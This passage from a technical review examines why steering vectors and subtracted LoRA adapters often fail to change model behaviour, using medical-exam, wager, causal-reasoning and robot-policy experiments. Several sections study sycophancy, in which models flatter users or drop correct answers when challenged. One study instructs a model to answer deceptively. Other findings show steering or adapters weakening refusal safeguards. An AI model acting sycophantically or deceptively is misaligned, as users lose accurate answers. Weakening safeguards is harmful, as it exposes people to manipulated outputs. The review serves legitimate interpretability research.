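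Steering raised the scores of both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite when the user was wrong, under both scoring methods. When the user was right, it lowered scores in every combination of model and scoring method except Qwen's response choices. DeepSeek's response-choice score rose by 0.31 when the user was wrong and fell by 0.29 when the user was right. This looks more like general opposition to the user than a preference for the truth.

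Written answers showed the opposite pattern. Three people rated whether each answer stated the correct fact. In DeepSeek, steering increased the share of mistaken users who were given the correct fact by 17 percentage points, with no sign of harm for correct users. In Qwen, the share rose by 1.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither scoring method would have predicted the result in both models.

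Most research on steering has not tested for side effects of this kind. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé argue that steering should preserve general abilities such as fluency and knowledge, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included tests of general abilities, two included tests of related behaviours, and none included tests under such conditions.

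Their own experiments show why the last check matters. They steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities and, in ordinary tests, their refusal of harmful requests, but they became easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts. This happened even when the data used to build the vectors included examples of refusing harmful requests.

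## Why can a direction that predicts an answer fail to change it?

Steering along a direction sometimes fails to change a model's answer as intended, even when the direction predicts the answer or whether it will be right. Sadeghi and Becker found a hint of this in their comparison, where the best direction for reading a concept was almost never the best one for steering. Steering may fail because the model does not use the direction, or because the direction also carries something the task requires. The edit may come in the wrong place or at the wrong time, or later layers may undo it. Different questions may also need different changes, which one fixed vector cannot provide.

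### Medical questions that the model can usually answer

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, gives the most detailed example. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical exams ten times each, writing out its reasoning. About 31 percent of its wrong answers came on questions that it got right in at least six of the ten attempts. Liu labels these failures "overthinking" without claiming that overthinking causes them. They seem easy to correct by steering because the model can find the right answer. On 1,273 separate test questions, a majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, to 72.7 percent.

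At the last token of the written answer, a linear probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy. It distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common class. The paper's abstract calls the 71.6 percent "balanced accuracy", which averages the success rates for the two classes, but the main text gives the balanced accuracy as 62.3 percent.

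Liu then tried 29 configurations for steering the model from overthinking towards correct answers. They used mean differences, probe weights, combinations of directions, several layers at once, and vectors recorded at the end of the prompt. The table shows some of them, followed by two other kinds of edit.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Vector matched to the type of failure, strength 1.5 | −0.2 |
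| Vector matched to the type of failure, strength 3 | +0.2 |
| Matched vectors in five layers | −1.6 |
| Matched vector from the end of the prompt, strength 1.5 | +1.6 |
| Weights of the overthinking probe, strength 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Weights of the overthinking probe, strength 3 | −3.8 |
| Direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Ablation of the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Trained nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

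The 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. None of the 29 configurations reliably raised accuracy. Seven lowered it by a statistically detectable amount, between 3.0 and 12.1 points, and the other 22 changed it by between −2.6 and +1.8 points. The abstract, however, describes all 29 as having about zero effect.

Liu estimates the power of each test at about 20 percent, so one test would miss a real effect about four times out of five. To show that the tests are convincing together, the paper gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ that all configurations would come out near zero if the true effect were at least 2.5 points. But the 29 configurations aren't independent tests. They share the same questions, and many use similar vectors, so their errors are related. Even so, the matched vector's confidence interval makes a large benefit unlikely. Nine configurations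 in Qwen2.5 7B also changed accuracy by less than one point.

The edits did affect the output. In three conditions that Liu reran, 38 to 56 percent of the answers changed. Random sampling may explain some of this, since the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0 and 67.4 percent from run to run. For the matched vector at strength 1.5, the published rates imply that about 142 wrong answers became right and 144 right answers became wrong, so the average effect was close to zero.

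### The model may not use the direction

A direction can track a property without influencing the answer. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, which average (1, 3) before correct answers and (0, 0) before wrong ones. Suppose also that the margin for the correct answer is twice the first number. A probe could predict correctness from the second number alone, but adding (0, 3) would leave the margin unchanged. A direction can also be partly causal, like the mean difference (1, 3), which would raise the margin by 2, entirely through its first number. Scaled to length 1, this vector would raise the margin by only 0.63, compared with 2 for the vector (1, 0).

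Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a direction that may have no influence on behaviour. In experiments, people tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper and fewer after one that has been settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts about open and settled outcomes to build a mean-difference vector at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The vector also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts.

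They then added the vector at the last token of 648 prompts that asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. The median change was zero for both answers at every strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they added or subtracted the vector.

Differences between prompts also suggest that the direction is a by-product. Without steering, wagers were 84 francs higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the projection. Controlling for features of the prompt, such as its topic and the sums involved, reduced this difference to 5 francs, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection had almost no correlation with the difference in wagers (0.07) and none with the difference in risk level (0.00).

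However, the edit may have been too weak or in the wrong place. As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each outcome as realized or on paper. Steering towards "realized" raised the share of that label from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0 percent. Without steering, 52 percent of the labels were correct, close to chance. The control also used a slightly different vector, and some of its prompts repeated the instruction. The control is therefore weak evidence that the procedure could have changed the wagers.

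The model may also have had no realization effect for steering to control. In a separate prompt-only test of several models, larger settled losses went with higher wagers, the opposite of the human pattern. The steering experiment recorded only the numbers the model wrote, so it would have missed small shifts in the probabilities of those numbers.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a direction with a partial causal effect on a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A probe direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Ablating this direction flipped 18.1 percent of the answers and left the rest unchanged.

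To find out which parts of the direction mattered, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the logits for "True" and "False" responded to a small change in it. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. They then removed sets of 16 features.

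| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features on both lists produced two thirds of the full direction's effect. Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's own score about three times as much but flipped fewer answers. One reason is that alignment ignores whether a feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for each feature's activity, they found 16 features whose removal flipped 17.6 percent of the answers.

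In a test on 800 statements, removing the features on both lists lowered accuracy from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, mostly by turning "True" into "False". This suggests that even the causal features did not simply control truthfulness. The results come from one layer of one model, but they show that a probe can combine features that affect the model's answers with others that have little effect on them.

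### The task may need the same direction

Liu's own explanation for the medical results is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer the questions. Liu compared the vectors for three types of failure (overthinking, missing knowledge and faulty reasoning) and measured how much of each was specific to its type:

specificity = ‖part of v perpendicular to the shared direction‖² / ‖v‖²

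If the shared direction is (1, 0) and v = (3, 1), the specificity is 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1. In Llama, the average specificity was 0.119, so on average about 88 percent of a vector's squared length lay along the direction that all three types shared.

Adding this shared direction led to a loss of 12.1 points, even though it runs from wrong answers towards correct ones. The published rates imply that it corrected about 125 wrong answers and made about 279 correct ones wrong.

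Ablating the overthinking direction also lowered accuracy. It corrected 131 answers but spoiled 177, a net loss of 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, the loss was 3.9 points, while ablating ten random directions changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +3.3 points, so the harm depended on which direction was ablated. The abstract calls this test LEACE, the name of a method that removes all linearly readable information about a concept, but Liu used ordinary directional ablation and says in a footnote that the full method remains untested. A variant that adjusted the direction for the spread of the activations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

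These results fit the idea of overlap, but Liu acknowledges that the direction might be a necessary part of correct reasoning. A bias towards one answer option may also have contributed. Steering made one option unusually common, at 33 to 52 percent of all answers, and such a bias would make many correct answers wrong even if the direction had nothing to do with reasoning.

Liu suggests checking a direction's specificity before steering with it, because a refusal direction that did change the model's behaviour scored 0.999. This is weak evidence for the measure, since the refusal direction was not used to define the shared direction, and almost any unrelated direction would score close to 1. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically score above 0.999, and most random directions steer badly. When Liu included the refusal direction in calculating the shared direction,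 the score for refusal fell to 0.851 and the score for overthinking rose to 0.335. High specificity therefore does not show that steering will work, though low specificity may still be a useful warning.

### The edit may be in the wrong place

The same information can be readable in several parts of a model but more useful for steering in some than in others. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on TruthfulQA questions after the user replied with a remark like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

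In Gemma 3 4B, linear probes on the residual stream distinguished sycophantic from steadfast dialogues with up to 99.6 percent accuracy. Probes on individual attention heads detected this difference in only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers used the probes' weights as directions to steer different parts of the model away from sycophancy. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

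| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads, probe directions | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random directions | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Steering the attention heads halved the rate at which Llama reversed correct first answers. Steering the residual stream lowered it by 7.5 points, but random directions in the heads or the MLP lowered it by about as much. In Gemma, only steering the heads helped, and only slightly. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the set was that size, Gemma reversed 35 of 86 correct first answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance, while Llama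 went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84.

On two other sets of questions, steering the heads lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and the set. On one of these sets, the prompt did about as well as steering in Llama.

These results do not rule out steering the residual stream in general, because steering heads also steers the stream. A head's output passes through a matrix W_O before it enters the stream, so adding a vector u to that output adds W_O u to the stream. Steering heads differs in that it uses other directions and acts at several points. The probe on the stream may have supplied a poor direction. The contrasting dialogues differ in the model's second answer, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting an apology that the model has already written. Such a direction need not affect the decision to back down.

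Genadi and colleagues also compared the sycophancy directions with Li and colleagues' directions for truthfulness. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness improved its first and second answers but hardly changed how often it abandoned an answer when challenged. So a direction that makes answers more accurate may not make the model keep them.

### The edit may come at the wrong moment

A probe applied to a finished answer can use information that didn't exist when the model began to write. In the medical experiment, a probe at the end of the prompt identified overthinking with only 54.4 percent balanced accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Most of the signal the probes could detect therefore appeared while the model was writing, so it is more useful for judging an answer than for preventing a mistake. When Liu used a probe to discard the 40 percent of test answers that looked least reliable,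 accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Using a probe to choose the best of ten attempts raised accuracy by 5.3 points.

Steering early should help if late timing is the only problem, but it did not in a smaller experiment by Liu. Steering only the first half of each answer lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, while steering only the second half or the whole answer each lowered it by 7.0. However, the vector came from finished answers, and it may represent something different near the start of an answer. Vectors recorded at the end of the prompt avoid this problem, but they changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

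The model's answer may also be fixed before the edit takes effect. Liu cites Zur and colleagues (2025), who found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its activations still show uncertainty.

Another approach is to use a probe to choose when to steer. On 300 questions, Liu applied the vector only at tokens where a probe predicted a wrong answer. The best version raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. The probe was trained on the last tokens of finished answers, and it predicted a wrong answer at 93 percent of the tokens in the middle of the reasoning, so it did little to narrow down when to steer.

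*Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports an experiment on a small transformer (25.7 million parameters) that answers questions about cause and effect in artificial worlds. In some of these worlds, two quantities rise together even though raising one lowers the other. The model tends to base its answers on the misleading correlation, although a probe can read the causal structure from its activations.

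Xun built a detector to apply a correction only in such worlds. The detector raised no false alarms on the validation data used to calibrate it. In the final test, it switched the correction on for about 7 percent of the answers that did not need it and for none of the 2,400 that did. The model therefore gave exactly the same answers as the original in the worlds where the correction was needed. Xun first concluded that the correction did not help, and only noticed from the records of individual answers that it had never been active in those worlds.

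### Later layers may undo the edit

Later layers can cancel what a researcher adds to the residual stream. Liu cites McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who identified circuits that counteract steering.

Full cancellation can't explain every failure. In the medical experiment, accuracy fell by 12.1 points with the shared direction, so later layers did not completely undo that edit. They might still have removed the useful part of the vector and left its side effects. Cancellation is harder to rule out in the wager experiment, where the median answer did not move.

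Researchers can test for cancellation by comparing the steered and unsteered activations at each later layer. If the difference along the steering vector quickly shrinks, or a later layer adds something in the opposite direction, cancellation is likely. If the difference persists up to the output and the answer still does not improve, the failure needs another explanation.

### One vector may not fit every question

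A mean difference describes what correct answers have in common on average, but different wrong answers may need different changes. A fixed vector may therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, which would fit the 142 medical answers that were corrected and the 144 that were made wrong.

Within each type of failure, the activations also varied by two to four times the distance between that type's average and the average for correct answers. Even when Liu shifted the overthinking activations by exactly the difference between the two averages, only 58 percent moved closer to the correct class.

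Liu therefore trained a small network to compute a separate change for each activation. The network compresses the activation's 4,096 numbers to 64, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result back to 4,096. The code adds this output to the activation at layer 16. Liu trained the network on 3,200 activations to move those from overthinking towards the average for correct answers, with a penalty for changing activations that were already correct.

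On the test questions, the network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8 to 69.7 percent (p = 0.025). This suggests that an input-dependent change can work better than a fixed one. But the 2.8-point gain is smaller than the 3.4-point range between runs of the unsteered model, so it needs replication. The experiment also can't show whether the improvement came from the nonlinear function, the dependence on the input or the training.

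Training a vector to change answers may matter a good deal. Sinii and colleagues improved mathematical reasoning with fixed vectors trained directly on whether the answers were correct. Liu's fixed vectors came from averages and probes, which describe how right and wrong answers differ but are not optimised to turn wrong answers into right ones. Liu's negative result is therefore strong evidence against those ways of choosing a vector, but weaker evidence against fixed vectors in general.

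Results from Xun's small model are evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Xun first showed that an edit could work in principle. In suitable worlds, replacing the middle-layer activations at the tokens that describe the observations produced, on average, 89 percent of the change in behaviour produced by blanking out the observations. Xun then averaged the difference between activations with and without the observations over these tokens, and added the resulting vector at every one of them. This time there was no detector, so the edit was always active.

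Xun fitted a line to the model's answers as a function of the true causal effects. A perfect model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The criterion for success, fixed in advance, was an intercept of at most 0.08.

| Strength | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.572 |

The intercept improved but stayed far above the criterion. Computing a separate vector for each input, rather than using a fixed one, changed the result by less than 0.03. The slope also moved away from 1. At strength 1, the intercept and slope had both fallen by about 30 percent, as they would if the edit shrank every answer by the same proportion. That would not mean the model had begun to use the causal structure.

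Xun concludes that linear directions at this site can't change the answer, whether they are fixed or adapted to the input. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It tested only two strengths, too few to establish that the effect levels off. Replacing an activation is also equivalent to adding the difference between the new activation and the old one. The successful replacement made a different change to each token, whereas steering added the same vector to all the observation tokens, so the vector may have failed because it didn't vary between tokens.

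### Unequal effects of adding and subtracting

Researchers often find an effect when they add a vector but not when they subtract it, or the other way round. If they used only a few examples, this is weak evidence of a real asymmetry.

In Liu's positive control, Llama refused 4 of 50 borderline requests without steering. Steering towards refusal raised this to 9 at the best of several layers and strengths, while steering with the opposite sign left it between 3 and 5. The control shows that the code could change behaviour, since in 7 cases only steering towards refusal produced a refusal, and the reverse never happened. The vector might work in only one direction, but the control provides little evidence about whether the two signs are equally strong, because 4 initial refusals left almost no room for a decrease and the increase was just 5 requests.

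In larger samples, an asymmetry can also look exaggerated if the model gave one answer much more often before the edit. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that ranked high on both lists, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. But the unedited model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so the rates were 12.1 and 4.4 percent, a ratio of about 3 to 1 rather than more than 20 to 1. Measuring the answer margin for both signs would avoid much of this problem.

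### Steering where the logit lens reads nothing

A direction can also change an answer but fail to predict it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving capitals, plurals or the first letter of a word, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation for prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them.

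Nadaf used the logit lens to test whether the answer was already readable. This method needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. The answer counts as readable if its first token is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model, where success means an accuracy above 10 percent.

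| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected to find many cases where the answer was readable but steering failed. There were only three, compared with ten of the opposite kind. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached an accuracy of 88.0 percent, while the lens found the answer in at most 5.6 percent of cases at any layer. (The average over differently worded prompts was lower, at 66.5 percent.)

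The lens can only find information in the form that the output matrix uses, so Nadaf also trained a nonlinear probe, and a control probe on randomly reassigned answers. The nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases. For the colours of objects, it put the right answer in its top ten 82 to 88 percent of the time, but the control did at least as well. Because a probe can succeed by listing the few common colours without using the activation, Nadaf rightly did not count these cases as readable.

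In the remaining five cases, the lens's failure to find the answer does not prove that the information was absent. The comparison is also uneven. Nadaf steered at many layers and strengths and searched several generated tokens for the answer, but applied the lens to unsteered prompts and looked only for the answer's first token. An unsteered prompt has no worked examples, so the model may not yet be doing the task that the vector introduces.

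Another result suggests that this difference in scoring matters. In the capitals task, the lens found the answer in at most 7.8 percent of cases, even after steering. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so it should have found the expected token there if the steered model had usually begun its reply with it. The answer may often have come later in the reply or begun with a differently written token.

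In Mistral 7B Instruct, steering raised the lens's success rate for the colours of objects from 1.2 to 91.8 percent, so the vector led the model to compute an answer that the lens could not read before.

Function vectors worked best when Nadaf added them in early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, but answers typically became readable only after layer 20. This fits Todd and colleagues' evidence that such vectors trigger further computation. When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors, the top words were mostly meaningless, even for vectors that steered with over 90 percent accuracy. Liu took a similar result for the overthinking direction as a sign that it was unsuitable for steering, but Nadaf's results show that a vector can produce meaningless words under the lens and still steer well.

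## Why can subtracting an adapter leave answers unchanged?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, subtracting an adapter almost eliminated toxic text. But adapters are not tested with their sign reversed during training, and in other cases the target behaviour remains after subtraction.

### Robot skills that survived subtraction

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in robot policies that contain a language model but produce movements instead of text. The main policy has about 1.4 billion parameters and can do ten tasks in a simulator. For each task, the researchers used rank-64 LoRA adapters to train a separate expert, starting from the weights that existed before any of this training. They then subtracted an expert's weight change from the main policy and ran 20 attempts at every task.

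| Task whose expert they subtracted | Success before | Success after | Success kept on the other nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 95% | 0% | 44% |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Open the top drawer, put the bowl inside | 95% | 5% | 51% |
| Push the plate to the stove | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 100% | 15% | 64% |
| Bowl on the stove | 100% | 100% | 44% |
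| Turn on the stove | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Bowl on the cabinet | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Bowl on the plate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine bottle on the rack | 95% | 0% | 0% |

After the researchers subtracted the expert for putting the bowl on the stove, the policy still completed that task in all 20 attempts, while success on the other tasks fell by more than half. The edit clearly affected the model, but it damaged almost everything except its target. Increasing the strength did not solve the problem. The policy could still do the two stove tasks until the strength reached at least 1.25, and at 1.5 it failed at all ten tasks.

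The tasks themselves do not seem to explain why subtraction fails. Subtraction stopped OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters, from putting the bowl on the stove, and it suppressed both stove tasks in a third policy, π0.5. The result can also change between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained the expert for the middle drawer three times with the same settings, changing only how the data were shuffled. Subtracting two of these experts at a strength of 1 reduced success to 5 percent or less, but subtracting the third left it at 70 percent. A single failed subtraction is therefore weak evidence about a behaviour, or even about a training recipe.

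These experiments measure success at physical tasks in a simulator, so the rates may not carry over to a language model's answers. They do show that an intervention can have no effect on its target but large effects elsewhere, and any explanation has to account for both.

### The adapter may be inactive on the test inputs

An adapter has no effect on an input x that A maps to zero, whether the researcher adds or subtracts it. The singular value decomposition shows which inputs these are. It writes the adapter as a sum of at most r parts:

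BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part has an input direction vⱼ, an output direction uⱼ and a strength σⱼ, called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so do the output directions. The size of the adapter's contribution is therefore given by

‖BAx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ · x)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣ · x)²

Suppose a rank-2 adapter has singular values of 5 and 1, and its input directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Three inputs of the same length then get very different responses:

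| Input x | Length of x | Size of BAx |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 15 |
| (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

An adapter trained on one kind of text may do almost nothing on test questions of another kind, because their activations may lie mostly outside the adapter's input directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random input has on average only 0.2 percent of its squared length within the eight input directions of a rank-8 adapter. But real activations often share a large common component, and an adapter whose input directions overlap with this component will respond to nearly every prompt.

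The algebra is exact for one matrix, and work on image generators suggests that it also matters for behaviour. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, use the formula to find out what an unlabelled adapter has learned. Prompts that aligned more closely with the adapter's main input directions were much more likely to produce consistent images that differed from the original model's. Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025), in *LoRAtorio*, compared image generators with and without adapters. Their outputs were more similar when the prompt lay outside the adapter's training domain, but some changes in style remained. The outputs also differed when there was no prompt.

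Some evidence from language models counts against the explanation that the adapter is inactive. The adapter for risky choices in Gemma 3 12B was active even on a passage about poetry, and the trait adapters in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* acted largely like a constant vector. Inactivity is therefore less likely to explain unchanged answers when an adapter has learned a broad trait than when it has learned to respond to a particular topic or format.

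A researcher can test this explanation by computing ‖BAx‖ / ‖Wx‖ for every adapted matrix on both the training and test inputs. A much smaller ratio on the test inputs would support it. The inputs x should come from the model with the adapter subtracted, because changes in early layers alter what later adapters receive.

Wang and colleagues used a related measure on their robot policy. They subtracted a small multiple of each expert, measured how far the language model's final activations moved on that expert's own task, and divided this by the average movement on the other tasks. Two of the three resistant tasks, putting the bowl on the stove and putting it on the cabinet, had the lowest ratios of the ten tasks, both 0.86. The ratio separated the tasks where subtraction worked from those where it failed fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But the third resistant task, turning on the stove,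 had a ratio of 1.03, and in another set of tasks the only skill that subtraction suppressed had the lowest ratio. A weak response on the relevant inputs can therefore explain at most some of the failures.

### The model may have another route to the behaviour

Training adjusts an adapter to produce a behaviour but doesn't specify which computation should produce it. If the original model already shows the behaviour to some degree, the adapter may strengthen the existing computation or add a second one. If it adds a second one, subtracting the adapter might affect only that computation and leave the original in place.

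This alone would not make subtraction fail. If the new route simply added 2 to the answer margin, reversing it would take 2 away, even with the old route intact. A null effect also requires something that stops the reversed route from pushing in the opposite direction. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, can do this. Suppose the old route contributes 3 to the margin for agreeing with the user, and the adapter feeds a ReLU unit that was previously at 0:

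| Model | Old route | Input to the new unit | New route | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Adapter added | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Adapter subtracted | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

Adding the adapter makes the model agree more strongly, but subtracting it has no effect when the ReLU units it acts through are already inactive. Most current language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so subtraction would usually have a small effect rather than none.

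This explanation follows from the algebra, but the experimental support for it is indirect, because no experiment traced which computations the models used. The experiment on risky choices in Gemma 3 12B showed that training can produce quite different directions for the same behaviour. The robot experiments also fit the explanation. The main policy and the experts learned their skills in separate training runs, so an expert for putting the bowl on the stove may have used different computations from the policy. That would also explain why one of the three drawer experts worked so much worse than the others.

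Even a successful subtraction can leave much of the old computation in place. After subtraction had reduced the policy's success rate on the middle-drawer task to zero, Wang and colleagues trained it on that task again. After 250 training steps, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never seen the task still failed all 20. They conclude that subtraction probably masked the skill without erasing it. General experience with the robot could also speed up learning, so a stricter comparison would use a model trained on the other nine tasks. The test covers one skill and one training run.

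To confirm that an old route survives, a researcher has to locate it, for example by ablating parts of the original model until the behaviour weakens. The researcher can then ablate the same parts after subtracting the adapter. If the behaviour persists after subtraction alone but disappears when these parts are also ablated, it depends on computation that the subtraction left intact. If the adapter created a separate route, the behaviour should survive the same ablation in the model with the adapter added. Random ablations of equal size would serve as a control.

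### The opposite change in the weights need not have the opposite effect

Let m be the answer margin, θ the original weights and τ the full weight change from the adapter. For small strengths, a Taylor expansion gives

m(θ + ατ) ≈ m(θ) + gα + cα²

The number g is the slope of the margin in the direction τ, and c is half its curvature in that direction. As in the earlier example of a curved effect, only gα changes sign with α. With g = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the adapter has these effects:

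| Strength α | Linear part | Quadratic part | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.075 | +0.175 |
| −0.33 | −0.067 | 0.033 | −0.033 |
| −0.67 | −0.133 | 0.133 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

Adding the adapter at full strength raises the margin by 0.5, and subtracting it at full strength also raises the margin, by 0.1. No negative strength lowers the margin by more than g²/(4c), or about 0.033, and a strength of −0.67 leaves it almost unchanged. Training does not prevent this, because it rewards the total increase of 0.5 at α = 1 regardless of how much comes from the linear term g and how much from the quadratic term c.

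Attention provides a concrete source of the quadratic part. A token's attention to an earlier token depends on the product of a query q and a key k. If the adapter changes them by αδq and αδk, the product becomes

q · k + α(δq · k + q · δk) + α² δq · δk

The last term is the same for both signs. If δq · δk is positive, it increases attention to the earlier token whether the researcher adds or subtracts the adapter.

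The quadratic part matters most where the linear part is small, which is likely for anything the model already does well. For example, pre-training has already reduced perplexity on ordinary text, so perplexity can rise whether an adapter is added or subtracted. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding the toxic adapter raised GPT-2's perplexity by 0.56, and subtracting it at the same strength raised it by 0.23. If higher-order terms are negligible, the linear part is (0.56 − 0.23) / 2, or about 0.17, and the quadratic part is (0.56 + 0.23) / 2, or about 0.40.

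This result shows that adding and subtracting an adapter can change a language model's behavior in the same direction, but only for a side effect. The target behavior did respond to subtraction. Lowet and Kurzeja also found that their control adapter weakened the model's safeguards whether it was added or subtracted. In the robot policy, subtracting the expert for the middle drawer reduced success to 0 percent, and adding it reduced success to 50 percent. Success started close to 100 percent, so addition had little room to help, and the figures can't be split reliably into linear and quadratic parts.

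Measuring the answer margin at several strengths, both positive and negative, would test this explanation. Half the difference between the changes at α and −α is the part of the change that reverses with the sign, and their average is the part that does not. At small strengths, the reversing part should make up most of the change. In the example above, strengths of 0.1 and −0.1 change the margin by +0.023 and −0.017, which are nearly equal and opposite but may be too small to detect.

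### When is task arithmetic linear?

If a model's outputs depended linearly on its weights, subtraction would change every logit by exactly the opposite of what addition does. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested how close CLIP image models come to this. The researchers replaced each model f with its linear approximation around the original weights θ₀:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

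Here ∇f describes how the outputs respond to a small change in each weight. After ordinary fine-tuning, the linear approximation was clearly less accurate on the new task than the fine-tuned model itself, so fine-tuning had moved the weights beyond the range where the model is linear.

The researchers then subtracted task vectors from three sizes of CLIP and recorded the lowest accuracy they could reach on the target tasks while keeping 95 percent of the accuracy on a control task.

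| Model | Original | Real model, ordinary task vector | Linear approximation, same task vector | Linear approximation, task vector trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 24.0% | 14.8% | 10.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 19.2% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.4% | 18.0% | 12.1% | 7.9% |

Removing the nonlinear terms while keeping the same task vector lowered accuracy on the target task by a further 6 to 9 points. Nonlinearity therefore made negation less effective in these image models, although negation still worked. The experiment does not show that the target's own response was nonlinear, because the further drop could also come from less damage to the control task, which would allow the vector to be subtracted at a higher strength.

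The researchers attribute the success of task arithmetic to a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. A model has this property if adding any multiple of a task vector changes its outputs only for inputs from that task. CLIP came close to this near its original weights, but interference between tasks grew at strengths above 1. The definition does not restrict how outputs change within the task, where the response may be as curved as in the example with 0.2 and 0.3. A perfectly disentangled model could therefore keep a behaviour after subtraction, with its outputs on other tasks also unchanged.

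Later theory has mostly been about this interference. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) identifies a property that is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors perpendicular. To improve task arithmetic, its method encourages perpendicular vectors during training. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves an upper limit on how much negating one task can raise the loss on the others. The limit is small if fine-tuning made only small changes, but the proof does not guarantee that the target task gets worse.

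In the robot experiments, subtracting one expert often damaged other tasks, even though the experts' weight changes in the vision and language parts were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011. Across 56 pairs of tasks, the size of the cosine similarity had almost no correlation with the damage (−0.03). Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of a subtraction because they can't infer it from the geometry of the weights.

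### Format and style may dominate the adapter

Nearly all the training texts share a similar length, layout and tone, so these features may account for most of the weight change. If they do, they also limit how strongly a researcher can subtract the adapter.

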